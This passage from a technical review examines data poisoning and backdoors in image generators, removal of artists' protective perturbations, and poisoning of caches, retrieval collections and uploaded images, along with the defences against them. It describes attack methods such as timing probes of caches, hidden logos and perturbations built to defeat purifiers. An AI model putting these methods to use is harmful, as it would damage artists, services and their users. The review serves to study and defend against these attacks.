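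A service also has reasons to treat the same pictures as poison. Its software can't determine why someone altered a picture, and a vandal can download Nightshade as easily as an illustrator can. If enough altered pictures of dogs enter a training set, the damage affects every customer who asks for a dog, including those who have never copied anyone's style.

Researchers who publish removal methods argue that artists need to know how little protection they have. Hanna Foerster, who led the work on LightShed, told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade still risk having their work used for training without consent. Her team shares its code only on request and for research. Even so, a published method helps people who want to ignore an artist's wishes, and artists can't re-protect copies that others have downloaded.

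A service that only wants to protect its model can avoid much of this conflict by discarding any picture that seems to contain a perturbation, which also respects the owner's refusal. It needs to clean the picture only if it wants to train on it anyway.

### How a perturbation disturbs fine-tuning

Styborski and colleagues studied textual inversion, one of the lightest ways to customise an image generator. The user supplies a few pictures of an object and invents a word for it. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent the new word, leaving the generator unchanged, until prompts with that word produce images of the object.

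To see what the word was coming to represent, the team replaced it with random other words and mapped which parts of the picture the network then treated differently. The map highlighted the object for clean pictures, but for poisoned ones it was noisy and spread far into the background, especially at low and middle timesteps, where the picture contains less noise.

The training task explains this timing. At timestep 0, the picture contains no noise, so the network has no information about the noise it must predict. Its best prediction is zero whatever the prompt says, and training adds nothing to the word's learned meaning. At the last timestep, the input is almost pure noise, so the network can return it unchanged and leave hardly any error to learn from. Most learning therefore happens in between, towards the less noisy end, and a poison that maximises the prediction error over all timesteps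 has its main effect there too. Styborski and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the error on 1,000 pictures with and without an AdvDM perturbation. The perturbation raised the error at low and middle timesteps but not at either end.

The perturbation also covers the whole picture, because an ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change by the full amount. When the team trained on clean pictures, the prediction error decreased mainly within the object. On poisoned pictures, it decreased by the same proportion inside and outside the object, so training was fitting the new word to the background pattern as well.

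A defence called Safe-Zone Training compresses the pictures as JPEGs, trains only at the noisier timesteps and ignores errors outside the object. The table compares it with two diffusion purifiers, Regen and PDMPure. The scores, from an image-recognition model, measure how closely the generated pictures resembled clean pictures of the object. The column for poisoned pictures is an average over six poisons.

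| Method | Poisoned pictures | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Regen | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| PDMPure | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| JPEG compression | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Noisier timesteps only | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Ignoring the background only | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Safe-Zone Training | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The two diffusion methods seem to fail for opposite reasons. Regen does not harm clean pictures but leaves most of the poison's effect in place. PDMPure scores between 0.23 and 0.27 for every poison and for clean pictures, which suggests it removes the poison along with the details that identify the object. Both results depend on the settings, and the team used Regen's defaults and the published code for PDMPure.

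Avoiding the less noisy timesteps helps less than the analysis suggests. It raised the score from 0.10 to 0.25 for the main AdvDM poison but lowered it for three of the other five. It hardly helped (0.10 to 0.12) against one poison that affects every timestep because it targets the encoder, which compresses the picture before any noise is added. Most of the benefit comes from JPEG compression and from ignoring the background.

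Safe-Zone Training suits someone who wants to teach an already trained generator a new object. It would be hard to use when training a generator from scratch, because a model learns to draw fine texture at the less noisy timesteps and so can't skip them. A developer also can't ignore the background when teaching a generator a painter's style, because the style covers the whole canvas. The poisons in the test weren't designed to defeat this defence, and an attacker could use the analysis to decide what to target next.

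### Removing perturbations with diffusion models

DiffPure was designed for classifiers, which can tolerate some lost detail. GrIDPure adapts it to the larger pictures that people use to customise generators. It divides a picture into overlapping tiles, purifies each one separately and merges the results. It also replaces one long purification run with several short ones, each adding a little noise, so the picture's content is less likely to change.

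Noisy upscaling is simpler. The user adds random noise to the picture, then runs an upscaler, a diffusion model that enlarges pictures and has learned to remove such noise. Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr tested it in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2025) by asking people to judge the results. Martin, Chan and Ma report in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) that in some settings the judges could not reliably tell the cleaned results from unprotected art. Success depended heavily on the artwork, because flat colours and smooth shading made the perturbation easy to separate from the picture, while dense texture helped to hide it.

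The Glaze team responded to noisy upscaling and DiffPure with version 2.1, which it said was more resistant to attacks that use noise. It also pointed out that both methods reduce image quality, as *GLEAN* (2024) reports. Measurements of other purifiers support the second point. The loss of quality matters less to someone who only wants a generator to pick up a general style than to someone who wants a faithful copy of the picture.

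The most extensive comparison is by Zhao and colleagues, who introduced a purifier called EditorClean. Most protective tools optimise their perturbation against one model, usually a version of Stable Diffusion, but EditorClean uses a different one, an editing model based on FLUX. It adds light noise to the protected picture and has the editing model redraw the same scene without the noise. The developers trained it on about 2,000 public pictures with ordinary random noise, none of them protected.

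If a perturbation fails to transfer to a generator that redraws the picture, the new version doesn't contain it. Anyone can then use this cleaned copy with any model, including the one the perturbation was designed to disrupt. A classifier doesn't alter the picture, so a perturbation that fails to transfer to a second classifier has no effect on it but remains in the picture.

Zhao and colleagues ran 2,100 editing tasks on portraits, objects and animals with six protections, including Mist, AdvDM and PhotoGuard, a tool against unauthorised editing. Perturbations could reach 16/255. For each task, the team edited the original picture and the protected one, with and without cleaning, then compared the edits using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels (dB) how closely two pictures match pixel by pixel. A gain of 3 dB means that the squared error has halved. The table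 gives their Stable Diffusion 1.5 results, averaged over the six protections. The last column shows the effect of cleaning a picture that was never protected.

| Cleaning method | Protected pictures | Unprotected pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 dB | – |
| IMPRESS | 14.8 dB | 20.8 dB |
| GrIDPure | 16.4 dB | 16.6 dB |
| JPEG compression | 16.9 dB | 22.2 dB |
| EditorClean | 18.6 dB | 19.6 dB |

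GrIDPure's two figures are almost the same, so it removed nearly all of the protection's effect, and the remaining error came from GrIDPure itself. EditorClean helped more and did less damage. The paper describes EditorClean's results as close to a "clean-image baseline" of 19.58 dB, but that baseline was measured on unprotected pictures that had also gone through EditorClean. IMPRESS, which adjusts a picture until an encoder and decoder can reproduce it, was slightly worse than doing nothing. This result is consistent with the Glaze team's objection to an earlier claim that IMPRESS could defeat Glaze, although Glaze was not among the six protections.

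JPEG compression did better on fainter perturbations. When Zhao and colleagues halved the perturbation limit to 8/255, JPEG scored 20.3 dB against the DiffusionGuard protection, compared with 19.4 dB for EditorClean. EditorClean still scored higher against the other five protections, though by only 0.1 dB on one of them.

The fine-tuning tests are more relevant here than the editing tests because they involve training on the pictures. In one, the team used DreamBooth to teach Stable Diffusion 1.5 subjects from 19 categories, then measured the share of generated pictures that a classifier assigned to the right category. The share was 59% after training on unprotected pictures, 35% on pictures protected with Mist, and 24% on pictures protected with PhotoGuard. Cleaning the protected pictures with GrIDPure first raised the last two figures to 54% and 55%, and cleaning them with EditorClean raised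 both to 61%.

In the other, they used textual inversion to imitate three artists and checked whether a second model recognised the right genre of art. Without cleaning, it did so for 1% to 17% of the generated pictures, depending on which of four protections was used. After GrIDPure the range was 77% to 94%, and after EditorClean it was 98% to nearly 100%. The paper calls the gains from JPEG and GrIDPure "limited", which understates them. Genre is a coarse measure, though, since a generator can produce a recognisable Impressionist landscape without capturing what is distinctive about one painter.

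A person may not need a special purifier. Zhao and colleagues gave protected pictures to five other editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, and report that all of them edited the pictures about as well as clean ones. They support this with example pictures, not scores. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) also argues that ordinary image-to-image models can remove protections, and that the problem is likely to get worse as the models improve.

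### Removers that learn from the tool's own output

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network that takes in a picture and outputs only the perturbation that Glaze or Nightshade added. Anyone can run these tools on ordinary pictures, so a developer can make as many pairs of clean and poisoned versions as training requires. If the network's output is almost blank, the picture counts as clean. If it contains enough structure, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the perturbation.

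LightShed detected 99.98% of images poisoned with Nightshade, a kind of poison it was trained on, and flagged no clean ones. In principle, it also changes less of an image than a diffusion purifier, because it subtracts an estimated perturbation instead of regenerating the whole image.

*GLEAN* trains another learned remover on pictures processed with Glaze 2.1, which the Glaze team had strengthened against noise, and reports promising results. This suggests that updating a public tool offers only temporary protection from learned removers, because anyone can use the updated tool to make new training pairs.

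The same reliance on examples is a weakness against a real attacker, who can write a new poisoning program and keep it private, leaving the defender no examples to learn from. Foerster and colleagues report that a single LightShed model can recognise several kinds of perturbation, but the project's website describes its task as identifying "known poisoning techniques".

Martin and colleagues tested how LightShed responds to other patterns. They took six kinds of noise, including noise from Glaze and Nightshade, masked each in different ways and at different strengths, and laid the results over one clean picture. This gave 288 test images, 48 for each kind of noise.

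| Noise laid over the picture | Flagged by LightShed |
|---|---|
| Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100% |
| Nightshade | 93.8% |
| Fine random noise | 77.1% |
| Glaze | 50.0% |
| Random noise enlarged twofold | 41.7% |
| Random noise enlarged fourfold | 0% |

The paper's text presents the Glaze and Nightshade figures as detection rates for pictures protected by those tools, but the table's caption describes synthetic overlays. The arithmetic supports the caption, because the study had only nine protected pictures per tool, and no number out of nine gives 93.8%, while 45 out of 48 does. The 50% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often LightShed detects a normal Glaze picture.

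The bottom row matters most for a service. LightShed missed every picture with coarse random noise, which Martin and colleagues attribute to the noise being unlike the training examples. A picture can therefore contain an obvious alteration and still pass, although the coarse noise wasn't a working poison, so the test doesn't show that an effective perturbation could take this form. LightShed also flagged fine random noise, which is harmless, three times out of four, so grainy photographs could cause false alarms that a test on clean artwork would not reveal.

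The study also helps explain why known perturbations are easy to find. Glaze and Nightshade make changes that follow the edges, shading and main directions of the picture instead of scattering noise evenly. These changes are hard for people to notice but give a network a regular pattern to learn. Applying both tools made the pattern easier to detect, so an artist who combines them for extra safety may end up less protected.

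### Perturbations aimed at the purifier

Designers of protections have responded by targeting the purifier itself. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, September 2025) presents a perturbation called AntiPure, which is designed to make the purifier produce a flawed picture, so that the generator learns the flaws. Yang and colleagues rejected the alternative of a perturbation that survives purification and then disrupts fine-tuning as usual, because purification changes a picture at random by far more than the perturbation does, which makes the outcome too hard to control.

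A purifier is harder to attack than Stable Diffusion. It has no compressing encoder, which is the part of Stable Diffusion that perturbations exploit most easily. Its weights are fixed, so it can't learn from poisoned images. It also starts from a lightly noised picture, so the layout is already set and only fine detail can change.

AntiPure therefore works on fine detail. One part of the method pushes the purifier toward adding too much fine texture in each small patch, which creates a faint grid. Another makes the network's noise predictions similar at different timesteps, which makes it harder for the network to estimate how much noise to remove.

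Yang and colleagues tested AntiPure on two collections of face photographs with 50 people in each. They purified the protected photographs with GrIDPure, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them with DreamBooth and generated new faces. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which rises as a set of generated pictures differs more from real ones, and used a face-recognition model to score how closely the generated faces resembled the real person. Successful protection produces a high FID and a low resemblance score. The table shows the results for one of the collections, CelebA-HQ, with increasing amounts of purification.

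| Purification steps | Anti-DreamBooth: FID | AntiPure: FID | Anti-DreamBooth: resemblance | AntiPure: resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 124.6 | 54.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 84.8 | 60.0 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 81.2 | 68.8 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Purifying suspicious images more thoroughly weakens Anti-DreamBooth's perturbation but makes AntiPure's more harmful. With AntiPure, each extra purification step can add more flaws to the image.

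The effect is modest, however. With unprotected, unpurified photographs, the FID was 37.4 and the resemblance 0.69. AntiPure lowers the resemblance to about 0.60, and the faces still look like faces. Yang and colleagues say the result may not hide a person's identity but leaves enough visible flaws for people to recognise a fake. That may help someone who fears deepfakes, but the damage is far less than the collapse that some perturbations cause without purification.

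The comparison also lacks an important control, unprotected photographs purified with GrIDPure. Zhao and colleagues found that GrIDPure considerably damages unprotected pictures, so part of the rise in FID from 37 to 78 may come from the purifier alone. That damage doesn't explain why AntiPure's FID rises with more purification while Anti-DreamBooth's falls, but it makes the size of AntiPure's own effect uncertain.

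AntiPure also needs the purifier's weights. The picture's owner can realistically get them if the remover uses a public model, but the owner has to choose a target purifier before publishing the picture, and the remover can switch to another one afterwards. Yang and colleagues leave making the protection work better across purifiers to future work. EditorClean would be a demanding test because it uses a much larger model with a different architecture.

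### From protected pictures to a hostile training set

Success at removing artists' protections is only limited evidence that a service can clean poisoned images. Researchers can show that artists are exposed by finding a method that defeats each protection tool, even if the methods differ between tools. But a service with a training set of unknown origin needs one cleaning procedure that works on every poison an attacker might use.

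EditorClean comes closest to meeting that requirement. It removed most of the effect of six protections without having trained on any of them, and it doesn't need precise information about the perturbation. Removing strong protections such as Mist takes more added noise than removing faint ones, but a single medium noise level came within 0.8 dB of the best tested result for all six. The service, like any remover, also has the advantage of choosing its purifier after the attacker has posted the pictures.

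The fine-tuning tests covered a few dozen subjects and artists, and none of them used Glaze or Nightshade, so their results may not carry over to training an image generator. Even a cleaner with a high average success rate can still leave enough poisoned images in a large training set to do damage. In *Nightshade* (2023), 50 poisoned pictures were enough for an attack success rate of 70% to 80%. If an attacker posted 5,000 such pictures and a cleaner neutralised 99% of them, 50 would still work.

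Cleaning every picture would also be slow. EditorClean takes about a minute per picture on a single consumer graphics card, so a million pictures would take nearly two years. Most of those pictures would be harmless, and cleaning would make them slightly worse. A service could run a fast detector first and discard or clean only the pictures it flags, but this works only if the detector catches the poison, and LightShed's results suggest that it might miss a new kind.

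Attackers also have more freedom than artists, who want their pictures to look good and usually rely on tools that anyone can inspect. An attacker can accept visible damage, keep the method private and test it against public purifiers before posting. AntiPure shows that knowledge of the purifier can help an altered image resist cleaning, even when the changes are kept as faint as those made by protective tools.

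A convincing test would mix several unfamiliar poisons into a large, mostly unpoisoned training set, clean the whole set with one procedure, train a generator on it, and compare that generator with one trained on untouched data. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* comes close by fine-tuning a generator on 10,000 web pictures with different shares of Nightshade poison. But it uses only one, known poison, and it makes the generator's encoder more robust instead of cleaning the pictures.

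## How can a running service be corrupted, and does checking images before delivery pay?

A service can deliver corrupted content even if nobody has tampered with its model or training data, because attackers can often add to its cache, its retrieval collection or the files that its users upload. The service could use purification to clean or check each picture just before using it or sending it out, but this only works if the attack depends on a perturbation that the purifier can remove.

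### Planting a logo in the cache

In the cache attack by Sun and colleagues, a planted entry affects other users only if their prompts resemble it. The attacker therefore works the logo into prompts stolen from the cache, keeping as close as possible to the original wording. With FLUX, this produced 2,104 pictures with logos, compared with 1,580 when the logo's description was simply inserted into the same prompts.

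An attacker can tell from the response time whether the service has stored an entry in its cache. Skipping even 10% of the denoising steps made FLUX 0.92 seconds faster on an H100 graphics card, so a slow reply means the service generated the picture from scratch and stored it. In a related test with deliberately unusual prompts, planted entries stayed in the cache for up to 44 hours.

Purification would probably do little against this attack. The poison is a half-finished picture with an ordinary logo in it, and the service already denoises that picture for each new customer. Adding more noise first would weaken the logo, since Sun and colleagues found that logos often fail to appear when the service skips only a few steps. But the service would then have to repeat the steps that the cache was meant to let it skip. Sun and colleagues propose choosing at random among several similar cached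 pictures, filtering out logos and slowing down users who flood the service with requests, but they didn't test any of these measures.

Chatbots that use a semantic cache can have the same weakness. The cache matches questions by comparing lists of numbers, as NIRVANA does with prompts, but it returns a complete stored reply. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) presents an attack in which the attacker writes a query whose numbers match those of an unrelated question. Anyone who later asks that question receives the attacker's reply. Image denoising does not help here. *LaCache* (2026) proposes comparing the opening of the stored reply with the opening of a newly generated one before sending the stored reply.

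### Poisoned retrieval collections

An attacker can corrupt a collection of captioned pictures by adding false captions. The pictures themselves are unaltered, so a purifier has nothing to remove from them. In *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026), the attacker adds one false caption for each target question. On the MMQA question set, the search step returned the false caption in more than 35% of cases with every search model tested. On WebQA, another question set, the rate reached 90% with some models.

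Some systems search screenshots of document pages instead, which preserves charts and tables. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attack these systems by perturbing a single page, with a limit of 8/255. The perturbation must make the page's features resemble those of the target questions, so that the system retrieves the page, and make the model that reads it give the attacker's answer. The attacker combines both goals in one score and optimises the perturbation with a version of PGD.

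One page was enough to spread a false answer to chosen questions. It could also disrupt the answers to almost any question, but only if the attacker knew the system's models.

Of the attacks on retrieval, this one should be the most vulnerable to purification, because it relies on a faint and precise perturbation. Shereen and colleagues tested three other defences: retrieving five pages instead of one, rephrasing the question, and having a model judge the answer. Purifying document pages could introduce new errors, however, because a purifier that alters fine texture could also alter small print, such as a digit in a financial table. A service could avoid this by using the purified copy only to test the page and giving the model the original.

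Purification is much less promising when the attacker changes what a picture visibly shows. Suppose a user asks how many toes a rooster has, and the attacker edits only the foot in a real photograph of a rooster. The picture still matches the question, and an automatic caption will probably mention a rooster without counting its toes.

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated this process. One model plans the edit, an image editor makes it, and the planning model checks that the result supports the false answer. The first attempt succeeded for 73% of about 6,000 questions. Liang and colleagues then added edited pictures to collections of 30,000 entries and tested six models that answer questions from retrieved pictures. The whole attack, from retrieval to false answer, succeeded in 40% to 65% of cases, depending on the collection and the models.

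When a model had answered a question correctly from memory, adding the edited picture also made it switch to the false answer 62% of the time on average. Colour changes were the most effective and layout changes the least.

These success rates exclude questions where the first edit failed, although a patient attacker could try again. The models also received only one picture per question. In a smaller test where the search had already ranked the edited picture first, giving the models three pictures lowered the success rate from 71% to 63%.

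An edited foot looks like part of an ordinary photograph, so a denoiser should mostly preserve it. Even TruFor, which is built to detect forged images, flagged only 3.89% of a sample of 180 edited pictures. All three retrieval studies concern question answering, so they don't show how often a poisoned reference picture would corrupt a generated image.

### Hidden hints in uploaded pictures

An image that a user uploads for editing can also carry an attack. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* describes an attacker who runs a free image generator that hides a faint logo in its pictures. The generator adds a request for empty space and a solid background to each prompt, then shifts the colour values in the shape of the logo by 2 out of 255, which viewers are unlikely to notice. If the user later asks a trusted image editor to add a car to the picture, the editor may draw a car with that logo.

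The researchers tested six logos with 100 pairs of prompts each. After editing, the logo was visible in 52.3% of pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 36.5% of pictures from GPT Image 1.5. Without an attack, the average was 2.7%. However, they chose edits that suited each logo, and the attack depends heavily on this match. With a hidden Mercedes-Benz logo, 45% of requests for a car produced the logo, but only 4% of requests for a bag did.

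In another version of the attack, the attacker shares a poisoned generator that itself embeds the logo. The reported success rate is 32.2%, where success means that the logo was invisible before editing and visible afterwards. This rate excludes pictures in which the generator failed to embed a logo, so the rate for all its pictures would be lower.

A hidden logo is a faint perturbation, so purification might help, but the logo's size makes it harder to remove. With ᾱ at 0.9, as in the earlier worked examples, the noise at each colour value is typically about 21 times as large as the logo's shift. But a logo covering a tenth of a 768 by 768 picture spans about 177,000 colour values. Summed over those values, the shift is about 20 times the standard deviation of the summed noise, so the shape is still easy to detect in principle. The ECLIPSE experiments also suggest that diffusion alone removes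 broad, smooth patterns poorly.

The researchers' defence uses one model to find the plain background and another to repaint it. They didn't test purification of the whole picture. They count a picture as a success if a detector finds no logo, and report success rates of 87.4% against the free generator and 92.3% against the poisoned one. If these figures refer to edited pictures, as the paper's explanation for its weakest result implies, repainting reduced the share of Gemini's pictures with a logo from 52.3% to 12.6%, still well above the 2.7% without an attack.

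### A simulated check before delivery

In *Spear or Shield*, Du, Niyato and colleagues (2023) consider a service that fetches pictures instead of generating them. A user asks for a given number of pictures in some category, and the provider retrieves them from a public server to which attackers can upload. In the paper's example, an attacker perturbs pictures of Nike shoes so that a classifier labels them as Adidas. A user who wants Adidas shoes may then receive pictures of Nikes, notice the mistake and ask for replacements, each of which uses energy.

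The proposed defence has four steps:

1. The user requests some pictures.
2. The provider fetches them from the public server.
3. A diffusion model checks each picture, and the provider replaces any that it identifies as an attack.
4. The provider sends the pictures that have passed.

Du and colleagues call the attack data poisoning, which fits the broad sense of the term, although no model trains on these pictures. The attacker tampers with stored inputs, which makes the defender's task easier because rejecting a bad picture solves the problem completely.

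The paper doesn't specify how the check identifies a picture as an attack. One obvious way would be to compare a classifier's labels before and after purification. This could catch the perturbed Nike picture, but not one an attacker had visibly altered.

The case study is a simulation in which Du and colleagues assume a share of attack pictures and the energy each operation uses, then count how many pictures the provider has to send. They don't report how accurately a diffusion model identifies perturbed pictures of shoes. For the method itself, they cite an experiment on medical images.

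### The experiment on tissue scans

Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested purification on PatchCamelyon, a collection of lymph node tissue scans. Each scan is labelled by whether its central region contains cancer. The two classes are the same size, so guessing would be right half the time.

Training a diffusion model on about 30,000 scans took a couple of hours on one graphics card. The purifier was then compared with two simpler defences on 1,000 test scans perturbed using PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255.

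| Defence | Accuracy on clean scans | Accuracy on attacked scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 6% |
| Added noise, without denoising | 66% | 58% |
| Adversarial training | 70% | 57% |
| Diffusion purification | Close to 87% | 75% |

Adding noise without removing it disrupted the attack but also hid much of the tissue's structure. The denoiser recovered enough of that structure for the classifier to work almost as well as before on clean scans. Forty steps were sufficient, and using more noise made little difference until the accuracy began to drop at around 200 steps. (Adversarial training was at a disadvantage, because Ankile and colleagues could only make it work with a different, older classifier.)

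The test was fairly easy for the defence because the perturbations were a quarter of the common limit of 8/255 and the diffusion model had trained on the same kind of image. Ankile and colleagues describe their attacks as adaptive, but the formula they give maximises only the classifier's error and doesn't include the purifier.

They also measured how often the classifier was right after purification, not how often a check would notice an attack, but their figures put limits on the second number. The classifier labelled 6% of the attacked scans correctly before purification and 75% afterwards, so its answer must have changed for at least 69% of them. It could have changed for at most 81%, if purification made it mislabel every scan it had previously got right. A check that compared the labels before and after purification would therefore have missed between 19% and 31% of the attacked scans.

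This is roughly in line with the simulation by Du and colleagues, in which five of the first 50 delivered pictures were attacks despite a 29-step check. If 30% of the stored pictures were attacks, the check would have missed about 26% of them. The assumption is plausible for tissue scans with faint perturbations, but there is little reason to expect the same rate on a public server with pictures of every kind.

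### Rebuilding the energy figures

In the simulation, a user wants 50 pictures, and 30% of the pictures on the server are attacks. Sending a picture takes 4 watt-hours (Wh), and each denoising step takes 0.05 Wh. The provider keeps sending replacements until all 50 pictures are correct.

Without a check, 27 of the first 50 pictures were bad, as were five of their replacements and one of the next replacements. With a 29-step check, five of the first 50 were bad, as was one replacement. With a 48-step check, two of the first 50 were bad and none of the replacements were.

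| Steps per check | Pictures sent | Energy per picture | Total | Total in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 + 27 + 5 + 1 = 83 | 4 Wh | 332 Wh | 332 Wh |
| 29 | 50 + 5 + 1 = 56 | 5.45 Wh | 305.2 Wh | 305.2 Wh |
| 48 | 50 + 2 = 52 | 6.4 Wh | 332.8 Wh | 358.4 Wh |

The paper's energy total for the 48-step check is wrong if its retransmission count is right. The total equals 56 × 6.4, so Du and colleagues may have reused the 56 pictures from the 29-step run. With 52 pictures, the 48-step check uses almost exactly as much energy as having no defence, instead of 8% more.

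The abstract has smaller inconsistencies. It lists 32 undefended retransmissions, but 27, 5 and 1 add up to 33. It gives the defence's reduction in energy use as 8.7%, but the saving of 26.8 Wh is 8.1% of the undefended total. The published figure probably comes from dividing by the defended total, which results in 8.78%.

None of this changes the paper's main conclusion that a 29-step check saves energy. The more serious problem is the undefended run that Du and colleagues used for comparison. If 30% of the stored pictures are attacks, the first 50 should contain about 15 attacks, but this run had 27. Du and colleagues note that the number of attack pictures varies between experiments even when the probability stays the same, but normal variation would produce 27 or more only about 0.03% of the time.

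If a share p of the pictures are attacks, the provider has to send an average of 1/(1 − p) pictures for each good one. With p at 0.3, delivering 50 good pictures takes 50 / 0.7, or about 71 pictures, which use 286 Wh, 19 Wh less than the defended run. At the stated attack rate, a provider would therefore normally use less energy by sending everything unchecked and replacing whatever users reject.

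### When does a check save energy?

Suppose a check with k steps catches every attack and never rejects a good picture. The provider then sends exactly 50 pictures, and using the case study's costs, the check saves energy if

50 × (4 + 0.05k) < 50 × 4 / (1 − p)

which simplifies to

k < 80 · p/(1 − p)

At an attack rate of 30%, the limit is about 34 steps, and a perfect 29-step check would save about 13 Wh on average, or 4.6%. At 5%, the limit falls to four steps. Every purifier in these studies uses far more than that, except the single-step denoiser that Hong and colleagues applied to training sets.

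Even this formula overstates the benefit of checking. Like the case study, it counts the energy used for denoising only when the provider sends the picture, but the provider also has to check the pictures it rejects. If the provider had run the 29-step check on the same 27 bad pictures as in the undefended run and let five through, it would have rejected at least 22. Checking those would have taken about 32 Wh, more than the 26.8 Wh saving.

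A fuller comparison is also simpler. Sending a picture takes as much energy as 80 denoising steps. The provider spends k steps on every picture it fetches and saves one transmission for every attack it catches. The check therefore saves energy if

k < 80 · p · d

where d is the share of attacks that it catches. With 30% attacks, the limit is 24 steps for a perfect check and 18 for one that catches three quarters of them. A 29-step check can't save energy at that attack rate, however accurate it is.

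The next table shows how common attacks would have to be for a perfect check to break even. Ankile and colleagues used 40 steps, and DiffPure uses about 100 for small photographs.

| Steps per check | Attack share needed, charging only for pictures sent | Attack share needed, charging for every picture checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 12.5% |
| 29 | 27% | 36% |
| 40 | 33% | 50% |
| 100 | 56% | Impossible |

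These results depend on the assumption that one transmission uses as much energy as 80 steps. At the speed that Nguyen and colleagues measured for DiffPure, a step takes roughly 0.03 seconds. A graphics card that draws 700 watts would use about 0.005 Wh in that time, a tenth of the figure in the case study. If transmission still took 4 Wh, the limit for a perfect check at a 30% attack rate would rise from 24 steps to 240. But if transmission also took a tenth of the energy that Du and colleagues assume, the limit would return to 24. A reliable judgement of whether the check saves energy requires measurements of the energy used by both steps and transmission.

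Du and colleagues chose the 29 steps with another diffusion model, which they trained to produce good decisions instead of pictures. They compared it with a standard reinforcement learning method and with random choices. With only one whole number to choose, an operator could simulate every plausible value many times and pick the one with the lowest average cost. Averaging would also have shown that the undefended run was unusual.

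A provider can reduce the computation spent on checking by storing a cryptographic hash of every picture that passes, then skipping the check when it fetches the same file again. If it sends each picture ten times on average, the computation per delivery falls to a tenth. The advantage over not checking is smaller than this suggests, however, because a provider without a check could also keep a list of pictures that users have rejected. Each bad picture would then waste only one transmission, and the limit for a perfect check would again be 80p steps.

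### What the energy comparison leaves out

The 26.8 Wh saving claimed in the case study is worth only about half a cent at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The more important benefit is that the user receives far fewer wrong pictures.

If 30% of pictures were attacked and none were checked, a user would receive about 21 wrong pictures for every 50 good ones. A check that caught three quarters of the attacks would reduce this to about five. Checking every fetched picture with 29 steps would use about 39 Wh more than sending everything unchecked. That electricity would cost less than a cent, and the user would receive 16 fewer wrong pictures. A provider could reasonably pay for that even though the check wastes energy.

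Energy also measures harm only if users notice every bad picture and the only consequence is that they ask for another, an assumption Du and colleagues state explicitly. A customer who wanted Adidas shoes will probably notice a picture of Nikes, but someone who asks how many toes a rooster has may believe the edited photograph. Other pictures can do immediate harm that replacing them doesn't undo, for example if they are illegal or shocking, or if a program acts on them before anyone looks.

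A provider should therefore compare the cost of the check with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is an attack, and a 29-step check catches three quarters of these attacks. Based on the case study's energy figures, checking 10,000 pictures uses 14.5 kilowatt-hours, or $2.90 of electricity. That is about $4 per attack caught, so the check would pay for itself if a successful attack did more than $4 of damage.

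False alarms, which the case study doesn't include, can greatly change this result. At the rate estimated earlier for DiffPure, 10,000 pictures would produce about 480 false alarms. If staff had to review each one at a cost of ten cents, the total would rise to about $51, or $68 for each attack caught. False alarms matter less if the user wants any 50 pictures of shoes, because the provider can replace a flagged picture with another. If the user wants a particular picture, the provider has to review it, send it despite the warning or refuse the request.

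Checks also delay delivery. At the speed Nguyen and colleagues measured, 29 steps would take about 0.8 seconds per picture. This delay might be acceptable when a user asks for an edit, which already takes time, but it would be noticeable in a service that only looks up stored files.

Neither Du and colleagues nor Ankile and colleagues report a live service that purifies pictures before delivery, nor do the cache, retrieval and editing studies. Du and colleagues mention a deployed filter, OpenAI's Moderation API, but it flags unsafe content, not perturbations. The editing experiments provide some indirect evidence about current services, because the researchers sent their pictures to the commercial Gemini and GPT Image models. Hidden logos still became visible in about half of the pictures from Gemini and more than a third of those from GPT Image, despite whatever checks those services applied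 to the uploads.

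## Which kinds of poisoning does denoising leave in place, and what detects them?

Purification removes faint patterns that ordinary pictures don't contain. Many attacks on content services use no such pattern, so cleaning the pixels has little effect on them. Researchers have rarely tested purification on these attacks, and most of the limits below follow from how the method works.

Purification cannot correct a false caption. If a training set pairs a photograph of a cat with the caption "dog", the purifier produces a slightly different photograph of a cat with the same caption. Adversarial mislabelling is a partial exception, but only if the service purifies the picture before captioning it.

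A denoiser also preserves changes that turn one plausible photograph into another, such as an extra toe on a rooster. The copyright attack that scatters picture elements across several pictures leaves nothing to clean in any single one, because the harm comes from combining the elements.

Visible logos survive denoising because they are much stronger than the noise. With ᾱ at 0.9, as in the earlier examples, the noise typically shifts a colour value by about 42 levels out of 255. A dark logo on a pale background can differ from its surroundings by 150 levels, so enough of the logo remains for the denoiser to redraw it.

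When the trigger is ordinary words, there may be no suspect picture to purify, because a text-to-image service starts from a prompt and random noise. Purifying the finished picture doesn't help much either, because if the backdoor replaces dogs with zebras, the output is a normal picture of a zebra.

Purifying an input may destroy a faint trigger, but the backdoor stays in the model's weights, and the next intact trigger will activate it.

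### Early backdoor detectors

A backdoor changes how a generator turns noise into a picture, so defenders can look for signs of it in that process. T2IShield (2024) examines cross-attention, the part of the generator that links words in the prompt to regions of the picture. The attention maps for "dog" and "beach" normally differ, but a trigger that forces a fixed image can make the maps for all the words look alike. T2IShield treats this similarity as a warning sign, then masks words to locate the trigger and edits the model to remove its effect.

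Elijah, a repair method also from 2024, retrains a backdoored diffusion model using the shift that the backdoor causes in the data distribution as a guide.

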